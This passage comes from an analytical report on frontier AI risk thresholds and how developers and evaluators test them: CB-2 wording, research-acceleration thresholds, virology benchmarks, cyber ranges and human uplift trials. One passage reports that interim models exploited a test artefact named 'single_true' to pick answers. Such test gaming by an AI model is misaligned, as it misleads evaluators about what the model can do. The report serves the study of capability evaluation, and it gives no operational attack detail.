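"Hundreds" refers to the number of people the team could recruit from, not the number the model must replace. The size of this pool matters because a team with millions of dollars could probably hire one of ten thousand qualified people, so a model that did the same work would change little. If only a few hundred people in the world can do the job, most teams will never persuade one of them to take part.

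Only the change in harm level made the threshold more cautious. The new threshold includes a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 but not far more, which the old one excluded.

### A clarification or a higher bar

Anthropic describes the change as a clarification of what it had always meant. Its verdict on Mythos Preview supports this. While the old wording was in force, Anthropic already based its decision on the model's strategic judgment and sense of which hypotheses to pursue, which are what a team would hire a leading specialist for. On this account, the company had always been asking whether a model could replace such a specialist, and the May wording made that question explicit.

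Anthropic also says that the arguments in past system cards for why a model fell below the old threshold would work equally well for the new one. This is probably true, and it implies that those models are below the new threshold too. But readers also need to know whether a model that crossed the old threshold would cross the new one. Anthropic's assurance doesn't establish this, because it would hold even if the threshold had simply been raised.

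The August 2026 risk report is the best evidence for the other reading. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in it that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, acknowledging that possible uplift would have come close to conceding that the models had crossed the threshold. To maintain that they had not, Anthropic would have had to argue that the uplift did not extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19.

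In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted the replacement of scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario, but objected that the new text leaves out every other way a model could help. The most important omission is probably speed. A weapons program that already employs a leading specialist does not need a substitute, but a good model might help it finish much sooner. Anthropic has cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological programs, and in the Opus 4.8 card it admitted uncertainty about how much its models might speed up teams with existing expertise. Under the new wording, that uncertainty does not affect the verdict.

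Leaving speed out can be defended because a state with a working program can already do great harm, whereas a model that replaces the specialist increases the number of groups that can. A threshold for replacing specialists may deserve stronger safeguards than one for speeding up existing programs. But speeding up programs would then need its own threshold, and Anthropic's policy has none, since CB-1 covers people with basic technical backgrounds.

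The new text seems to record how Anthropic was already deciding, but it also sets a higher bar than the previous public text on everything except harm. The higher bar is harder to overlook because the wording changed shortly before the June verdict on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic called much less clear than its earlier ones. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally in either direction. He expects a company to reword a threshold if a seemingly harmless model technically crosses it, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it technically has not. He thinks companies should accept some real disadvantages before they change a rule with a decision pending, because that is when they are most likely to rationalize. A company that must reword a threshold could also publish its next verdict under both versions, so that outsiders could see whether the change had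 affected the result.

### Turning the new wording into a test

The new wording is easier to test than the old. An evaluator could recruit teams of recent PhDs, give half of the teams the new model, and give each of the others a leading specialist and the AI models of 2023. All the teams would work on a harmless design problem of similar difficulty, and graders would mark the results without knowing which team was which. The model would cross the threshold if its teams did about as well as the teams with specialists.

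The scarcity that makes this expertise a barrier also makes a comparison group of specialists nearly impossible to recruit. If 300 people in the world are qualified, even a small trial with 30 specialist teams needs a tenth of them. The evaluator would have to use fewer specialists, use less eminent ones, or ask a few of them for their opinion of the model's work.

She would also have to fill several gaps. The text doesn't specify how long the team has, so one evaluator could give the teams a month and another a year. It also doesn't specify whether a model crosses the threshold if a project needs three different specialists and the model can replace one. One evaluator might count that as a crossing because the team no longer has to recruit one of the few hundred. Another might read "end-to-end" literally and conclude that the team still cannot finish.

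In practice, Anthropic has relied on comparison and on expert opinion. For Opus 4.8 it ran only automated tests, with no red-teaming or trials with people. It concluded that Opus 4.8 was below the CB-2 threshold because Mythos Preview was below it and Opus 4.8 was no better overall. This reasoning is valid if the earlier verdict was right and the comparison covers the abilities that matter, but it cannot be used for a model that is stronger than all its predecessors.

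Anthropic had to judge Claude Mythos 5.1 directly in September. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but they were uneasy about how much depended on a handful of people. The exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. If half of all qualified chemists would judge a model to be over the threshold, a random panel of three would include none of them one time in eight, and a random panel of ten about one time in a thousand. The reviewers also pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological evidence, although it had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other risks.

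Anthropic has not presented CB-2 as a pass-fail test. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and left the CB-2 text unchanged, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, and it concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The new footnotes narrow what the argument has to be about, but the people assessing it still decide whether it succeeds.

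### Two meanings of "double"

The threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research has gone through more versions than CB-2, although its subject is easier to measure. According to Williams and Freund, until February 2026 a model crossed the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds in this area if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who worked only remotely. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. In the same log entry, Anthropic wrote that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic had taken the same approach with Opus 4, using filters instead of a report.

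Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, which a model would cross if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously defined the higher of its two thresholds this way. Version 3.0 also dropped the requirement that Anthropic explain how it had reduced the risks of a model that crossed the lower threshold.

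Readers then noticed that the new sentence could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, on April 2, Anthropic chose the first meaning and described the edit as minor.

The two readings put the threshold at very different points. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two years of that progress is 9 × 9, or 81 times, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. If AI tools doubled the speed of algorithmic progress without affecting the supply of chips, algorithms would improve 9 times instead of 3 and computing power would still improve 3 times. The combined gain would be 27 times, or a year and a half of ordinary progress in one year. To cross the threshold while chip supply grew at the same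 pace, the company would need algorithms to improve 27 times in a year, which is three times their usual speed. On the other reading, it might have crossed the threshold long before.

Anthropic had chosen a meaning for the threshold, but revised the threshold again in July because people had asked whether it would count if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be while the overall rate stayed flat. This could happen if chips became scarce and progress without AI tools fell to half its old speed, but the tools restored the old speed. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the trend might continue without accelerating. It remarked that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

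Under the current version, Anthropic crosses the threshold if either of two conditions holds. The first is that models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, with automation plausibly the main cause. The rate must be double both what the company would otherwise expect and the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. This is much more precise than "significantly help", but it describes the end of the automation process. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February verdict on AI research and objected that the argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation, which could also be dangerous.

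METR's review also shows that the February verdict rested partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. In summarizing the survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR asked for a larger sample and a finer range of answers. If it had seen only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

By August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz quotes scores of 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for an unreleased model, Model 2, on Anthropic's own test of how well models substitute for its researchers. The threshold contains no score to compare these with. Axios reported that the company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements from one model to the next.

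## Benchmarks and simulated attacks: turning a bottleneck into a score

Anthropic's automated biology tests have pass marks, unlike its scores for research ability. In its 2026 system cards, one mark is an end-to-end score above 0.80, and another is a score above 0.221, the average for human experts, on a question set called the Virology Capabilities Test. Readers can tell whether a model has passed, but not why the line is at 0.221 instead of 0.15 or 0.40.

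### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum divides capability assessments into three kinds, which need very different amounts of threat model.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already judged, as Anthropic did when it placed Opus 4.8 below its CB-2 threshold. The evaluator relies on that earlier judgment, so she doesn't need to specify an actor, a pathway or a harm level. She can use general tests, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a technical text, and finish within days. But the comparison can miss a new kind of ability. A model that can see a laboratory bench through a camera might help a beginner more than a stronger model that can only read. The Forum therefore wants experts to consider new abilities separately, even when a model's general scores are low.

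A bottleneck assessment tests whether an AI system has an ability that experts think attackers lack. The evaluator has to name an actor, a stage at which that actor fails, and a level of performance that would get the actor past it, but can leave the harm vague. For a model near a threshold, the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.

A threat simulation assessment covers a large part of a pathway, for example by having beginners carry out a series of laboratory stages with and without the model. The evaluator has to describe the people, their tools, their constraints and the order of the stages, but she doesn't have to guess which stage is the bottleneck, because she can watch where people get stuck. The Forum doubts developers can afford such a study for every model, so it suggests occasional studies of the risk from AI models in general, with developers applying the findings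 to representative models.

### How a bottleneck becomes 31 percent

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how a threshold is turned into pass marks. The High threshold for biology and chemistry is meaningful help to novices who want to create known threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks for these novices is learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people pick up through practice and seldom publish. It tests models on these skills with four question sets, each with a pass mark that it calls an "indicative threshold".

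| Test | Task | Mark | Where the mark comes from | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Pick every true statement about a laboratory problem | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Fix errors in published procedures | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63% | 90% |
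| TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48% | 63% |

The threat model gives OpenAI a reason to compare its AI model with experts. If beginners fail because they have no expert to advise them, an AI model that troubleshoots much worse than an expert does not solve their problem. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, this assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. If a beginner could succeed with a mediocre adviser, thresholds based on expert performance are too high.

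Even if the assumption is right, "expert" could mean several different scores. Anthropic and OpenAI both compare models with the same 36 virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic's cutoff is the virologists' average score, 22.1 percent, while OpenAI's is 31 percent, an estimate of their 80th percentile. A model that scored 27 percent would be above Anthropic's cutoff but below OpenAI's. Anthropic is worried about people with basic technical backgrounds and OpenAI about novices, but neither description implies that help from an average virologist would be dangerous, or that only help from one in the top fifth would be.

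The human scores are low because the scoring is strict. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer gets credit only if it includes all the true ones and no others. A model could therefore pass OpenAI's mark while getting more than two-thirds of the questions wrong. Some of the marks also depend on very few people. The 80th percentile of 12 scientists is roughly the score of the third- or fourth-best, so the mark for TroubleshootingBench could have been lower if one strong scientist had not taken part.

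Anthropic's 0.80 is harder to connect to a threat model because it doesn't come from a human score. To derive it, an evaluator would need to know how often beginners complete the real stages with a model that scores 0.80, and how often with one that scores 0.60. The Forum suggests using threat simulations, which can show which scores on a bottleneck test correspond to success in more realistic conditions. The evaluator would also have to decide what an end-to-end score measures. If a task has five steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, its average score per step is 0.80, but it completes the whole task only about a third of the time.

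How refusals are scored can also decide a result. The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions. Astra's scores imply that it answered 38 correctly, got 6 wrong, and refused or gave only a deliberately limited answer to the other 16. Counting those 16 as wrong gives 63 percent, well below the 80 percent mark. OpenAI counts them as correct, which gives 90 percent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Clinical trials use similar methods for patients who stop taking a drug. OpenAI's method is the most cautious of the three, and it makes sense when the concern is an attacker who can get past the refusals.

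The four tests are meant to measure roughly the same bottleneck, but they gave different results. Astra did worse than good scientists at fixing errors in published procedures and much better than them at fixing errors in unpublished ones. Perhaps the two tasks need different skills, or perhaps the group of 12 scientists was weaker than the group of 19. OpenAI treated Astra as High because it exceeded three of the four marks, and added that laboratory trials might eventually change this conclusion. A rule that required all four would have led to the opposite conclusion.

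### When the assumed bottleneck is wrong

A bottleneck assessment can't show that the chosen stage is the real bottleneck. Even if it is, the Forum warns that an attacker might get past it by combining two models that would each fail alone, one with good ideas and one that is good at practical details.

The actor in a threat model matters as much as the stage of the attack. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that creative ideas and novel design are among the important bottlenecks, but all four of its current tests concern design, and each asks the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that it was difficult to set marks for the three newest tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the mark on all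 four tests, including two of the newest, where it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60 and 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

The assumed actor is an expert, who may be able to design without help and want the model for something else. A model's failure at design is therefore weaker evidence against this threat than it would be if the actor were a novice, who couldn't do the design himself. The same low scores are much better evidence against the other route to OpenAI's Critical threshold, in which a model completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention, because no expert is there to make up for what the model can't do.

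OpenAI retired two earlier design tests because they were flawed. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true". In the other, a prediction program scored the model's designs, so a model could have raised its score by copying the program's mistakes.

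### What a pass means once every model passes

A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between models, usually because the best ones all score near the top. OpenAI believes this may have happened to two of its four High tests in biology and is considering retiring them. It has already retired the two cyber tests it used for its High threshold, one of them a set of capture-the-flag exercises. On ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Part of that score may reflect memorization, because on one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from its training data and used that instead.

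The Virology Capabilities Test has a related but different problem. It can still rank models, because Astra scored 56 percent and a better model could score much higher. But the marks of 22 and 31 percent no longer distinguish between the strongest models. A developer learns something new when the first model passes such a mark. After that, each pass shows only that the developer can't use this test to argue that the model lacks the ability.

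If the worry was a model that could replace an expert adviser, current models have already reached that point on this test. Nothing in the threat model has changed to justify raising the mark to 70 percent, just above what those models can do. The Forum instead suggests adding safeguards as a precaution or moving on to a threat simulation.

A test with a wide range of difficulty stays useful for longer. FrontierCyber uses real systems, which the security company Irregular groups by expected difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That shows a large improvement and leaves 140 challenges for later models.

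### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Experts arrange computers, services and security flaws into a chain, and a model has to work through it from its first access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed its 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. An earlier version of the model had managed 3 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

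A long chain can distinguish between models that look nearly the same on a test of one step. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that completed the chain 30 percent of the time would succeed at each step about 96 percent of the time, and a model that completed it 60 percent of the time would succeed at each step about 98 percent of the time. But detecting such a difference takes many attempts. If two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 out of 10 against 6 out of 10 would still appear by chance more than a third of the time.

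These ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so completing one shows that a model can attack a weak target.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build and represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning the builders considered how attackers might get in and designed the defenses accordingly. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for a model to find.

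The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the network. It must gain administrative control of the research section. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models received only this objective, and that they designed experiments and built their own tools to get past the defenses. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

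AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The head of AISI had expected the range to last much longer. Both models saturated it as a pass-or-fail test the first time AISI used it on them, but time and cost still separate them. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

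AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold for cyber. OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September, partly because the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. A model can meet the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in "many" hardened real-world systems. Zero Energy is weak evidence of this because it is a single simulated network. A model can also meet the threshold by devising and carrying out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal", which is close to what the models did.

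The conditions of the test limit how well it supports each part of that wording.

- "End-to-end": because of a configuration error, the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They may have been able to do that stage too, but these runs don't show it.
- "Hardened": the network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
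- "Targets": there was only one, small and with no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78 percent of the time on this network, but they are not evidence about any other network.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. But AISI notes that better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model might have improved the results. The evidence for Critical is strong for networks like this one, but much weaker for a company whose staff would notice an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run.

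"Hardened" has no agreed meaning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that several companies' thresholds mention well-protected targets, but that there is little consensus on which security practices count as best. By building Zero Energy, AISI has in effect proposed a definition that other evaluators can examine and dispute.

### Why cyber tests can cover the whole pathway

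Evaluators can test a whole cyberattack because a practice network has the same components as a real one. Breaking into it harms nobody, a computer can check whether the attack succeeded, and the evaluators can reset the network for the next run. At the median price, 12 runs cost about $2,000. A biological pathway includes stages that need hands-on work, materials and weeks of time, and nobody can safely or legally carry it out to the end. Biology evaluators therefore mostly test single stages, or replace the dangerous task with a harmless one of similar difficulty.

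Biology question sets and cyber ranges both require a detailed threat model, but the details differ. A question set needs no description of a target and can leave the harm level vague. Its value depends almost entirely on specifying the right actor and bottleneck, and if the evaluator has chosen the wrong stage, the scores won't reveal it. On a cyber range, she can see where each run stops, so she doesn't need to guess the bottleneck in advance, but she has to specify the target in detail, including its defenses, its software updates, the attacker's starting point and the goal. In Zero Energy, one mistake in this description removed a stage of the attack.

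A range also requires less detail about the actor, at least for some threats. The Forum finds that companies' cyber thresholds mostly concern either models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. To test for the second kind, the evaluator doesn't have to define a novice and needs only the attacker's budget and starting point. The budget hardly matters when a run costs $168.

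Ranges are less useful for measuring how much a model helps human attackers, and AISI did not test this. A model that can break into a network alone presumably helps anyone who can type in the goal, although that person still has to choose a real target and do something harmful with the access. A failure is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, but it may still be able to help a skilled attacker past the one step he finds difficult. Control of a research network also doesn't correspond to a particular level of harm, so estimating the harm requires a separate estimate of what attackers would do with that control.

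In biology, a person nearly always has to act on the model's answer before it can cause harm. Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test includes a detailed description of a laboratory problem, written by virologists and sometimes accompanied by an image. A beginner would have to notice that something had gone wrong, work out which details mattered, describe them to the model, and carry out its advice by hand. A model can score 56 percent on this test without anyone attempting those steps.

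## Trials with human participants: how actor, baseline and outcome change the result

A trial with people can include those steps, because the organizers see what beginners do with a model's advice. These trials usually compare a group using the AI system with a group that has only the internet, a design that has hardly changed since 2024. Reported results range from no effect to a fourfold gain. Better models explain some of the variation, but much of it comes from who took part, what the comparison group had, and what counted as success.

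### The trials of 2024

In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a trial in which 15 teams of three people planned the misuse of biology under one of four scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Graders found no significant difference between the plans and thought none of them was likely to succeed. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND added a team partway through because others were struggling with the chatbots' safety features. Its members had a lot of experience with language models, and their average score was almost double that of the comparable teams. RAND concluded that a team's members mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Measuring how much of the extra score came from the people would require an equally experienced team without a chatbot.

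OpenAI's trial, published soon afterwards, had 100 participants, half experts and half students. Each worked alone, with either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet only, to find the information that one particular scenario required. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift", which was not statistically significant. Walsh explains that critics objected to OpenAI's correction for testing many outcomes, because the result would have been significant without it. Researchers use such corrections because some outcomes may look significant by chance when many are tested at once. With ten outcomes, the usual correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

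That correction reduces the risk of a false alarm but raises the risk of missing a real effect, which a company trying to rule out a danger has more reason to fear. Which error is worse depends on the harm described in the threat model, so it can't be decided statistically.

The scoring also assumed that the attacker works alone. If a participant missed an early step, OpenAI gave no credit for later ones, so someone who missed only that step scored about the same as someone who knew nothing. This makes sense for a lone attacker, but not for a group in which somebody else knows the step.

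### Anthropic's preset ratios

Anthropic tried to decide in advance how to judge its May 2025 trial by fixing ratios between the scores of people with and without Claude. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write their plans, and the group without Claude scored 25 percent. Anthropic had set an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable risk, which meant a score of 70 percent or less. Its danger threshold was a fivefold uplift, which may have been impossible to reach. Anthropic also gave an alternative to the fivefold threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 points, it would have taken a score of 105 percent. If it means a score of 80 percent, a model could have reached it.

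Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower line, but the small size of the trial supports Anthropic's decision not to rule out the danger. Each group's score had a margin of 13 points either way, and at the extremes of those margins the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

A ratio also depends on how long the comparison group has to work. In November 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with PhD-level biologists, who wrote instructions for making a virus that is hard to produce. The two warning signs it registered in advance were a score more than twice the comparison group's and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, each of which would probably ruin the attempt. The group with the model scored 1.97 times as much and averaged 5.8 critical failures. Participants had four days, compared with two in an earlier trial of Opus 4, and the extra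 time improved the comparison group's results. Anthropic's figures imply that this group's score rose from about 27 to 34 percent. One more percentage point would have taken the group with the model past the twofold mark.

How much more helpful the newer model looks also depends on the measure. Between the two trials, the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, which suggests a slight improvement, but the gap between the groups grew from about 22 points to 33, which suggests the newer model was about 50% more helpful.

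In April 2026 Anthropic dropped the ratio for this task and said it would instead treat a result as notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. People with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which was far from the new mark but just met the November one. Anthropic had said in November that its marks were highly conservative and might change. It had used the trial as evidence about the upper threshold in November, but by April it used it as evidence about known weapons, because the virus and the method were already in the published literature. That is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic had dropped the November mark by the time the model had improved enough to meet it.

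A pass mark of 1.8 failures can be used to rule out a danger without a comparison group. If the people with the model had passed, Anthropic would have needed the comparison group to tell whether the model was the reason, and that group had only six people.

A second trial in April had no comparison group. Ten PhD-level biologists used the model to plan a catastrophe. A single plan would have counted as a warning sign if graders had judged it both credible and substantially improved by the model, but none qualified. Judging by the best plan instead of the average suits a threat model in which one capable attacker is enough, but a group of ten could easily include nobody with an ability that one such biologist in ten has.

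By September, Anthropic was using a different comparison. It had five teams plan the defense of a crop against an engineered disease, all with Claude Mythos 5.1 and people skilled at using it. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

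This comparison fits the CB-2 threshold, which concerns replacing scarce specialists, better than a comparison with the internet would. It is also demanding, since the specialists had the model too. But it can't show whether the model closed the gap or the gap was small to begin with. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it impossible without the model. This is some evidence that the model closed the gap, though none of them had tried the task without it.

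### Working by hand

The trials above graded what people wrote. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) instead tested laboratory work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task at the bench. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the AI had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would still appear about one time in four.

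Everyone who failed could try again. According to the paper's totals, four of five succeeded within two attempts with the AI and three of five without it, but its account of the second attempts adds up to only two successes without it. The uplift was 40 percentage points on the first attempt and either 20 or 40 points after the second. Few real attackers would have to stop after one failure, so the threat model should include the number of attempts.

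Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift is a clear concept only within an explicit threat model. For a lone, unskilled actor who wants to cause a public disturbance, it might mean finishing the work in a fixed time with poor supplies. For someone who wants to harm particular people, it might mean making enough of a sufficiently pure substance. The same bench work could then succeed by one measure and fail by the other. The result also depends on the actor's equipment. In an early version of the study, volunteers repeatedly got instructions from a different ChatGPT model to press a red button on machines that had none. An actor with other machines would run into other mistakes.

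They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish, which leaves room for the AI to help. Their own task was too easy, partly because staff helped volunteers who got stuck. But a task can be too hard for both groups, as happened in the largest laboratory trial.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience for the trial that CSIS describes. For eight weeks, participants worked four hours a day on harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, while the other half had the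 internet with AI tools blocked.

The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI did, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. With actual rates of 5 and 7 percent, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

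Other outcomes from the same trial looked better for the AI. In growing cells, one of the central tasks, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a gap of 13.5 points that was not quite significant. These figures count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, and the 17-point gap was significant. Under a 15-point threshold, the verdict would depend on whether dropouts counted. Clinical trials have the same problem with what they call intercurrent events. The second comparison probably represents a determined attacker better, although the people who stay in a trial may differ between the two groups.

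The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They lowered the pass mark for one of the central tasks to a fifth of its original value after the trial, but before they knew who had used AI.

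Each of these is uplift under some definition. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organizers described the question as whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Saving six days on a task that more than half of the comparison group completed doesn't count under that definition, but it would count if the threat model included police who might find the laboratory within a week.

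### Four times as accurate, and no better in the laboratory

In the same month as the laboratory trial, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. The 57 participants worked at a computer on eight sets of biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. The 4.16 is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself roughly tripled, from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, a result that would pass Anthropic's mark but fail OpenAI's.

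Two studies of whether AI helps beginners with biology differed mainly in the outcome they measured. In one, AI improved beginners' performance on hard questions by about 12 percentage points, a result that can be reported as making them four times as good at biology. In the other, the share who finished three laboratory tasks was about 1 percentage point lower with AI, with a wide margin of error. The participants were similar, both comparison groups had the internet without AI, and Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were available in both studies. The results conflict only if both outcomes are treated as measures of the same thing, "uplift".

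Hong and colleagues' range for a typical laboratory task ends at a success-rate ratio of 2.62, and Zhang and colleagues' range begins at an odds ratio of 2.63. From a 5 percent baseline, an odds ratio of 2.63 means a success rate about 2.4 times as high, so the ranges overlap slightly when both are expressed as ratios of success rates.

The computer and laboratory results would conflict if a lack of book knowledge were what stops beginners, because a large gain in answers should then have led to a large gain at the bench. The laboratory trial is some evidence against this explanation. Participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and on one of the harder tasks the models often recommended the wrong materials. However, too few people finished for the trial to be conclusive. The computer results are probably the better guide for a group that already has someone with laboratory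 skills, and the laboratory results are probably better for a beginner working alone.

Both trials may understate what a practiced user could do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, by 49 percent to 25 percent on one test. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison group had | Outcome | Size | Result |
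|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | Teams of three | Internet | Quality of a plan | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, early 2024 | Experts and students | Internet | Finding information for one scenario | 100 people | Mild gain, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Outside recruits | Basic internet | Quality of a plan | 8–10 per group | 63% with AI, 25% without |
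| Anthropic, November 2025 | PhD-level biologists | Internet | Quality of laboratory instructions | 10 with AI, 11 without | 67% with AI, about 34% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, December 2025 | Staff with no laboratory experience | Internet | Finishing a three-day task | 5 per group | 3 with AI, 1 without, on first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Novices | Internet, AI blocked | Finishing three laboratory tasks | 77 with AI, 76 without | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
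| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | Novices | Internet, no AI | Accuracy on computer tasks | 57 people | About 17% with AI, 5% without |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | PhD-level biologists | Internet | Critical failures in laboratory instructions | 12 with AI, 6 without | 4.3 of 18 with AI, significantly better instructions |

### What the comparison group had

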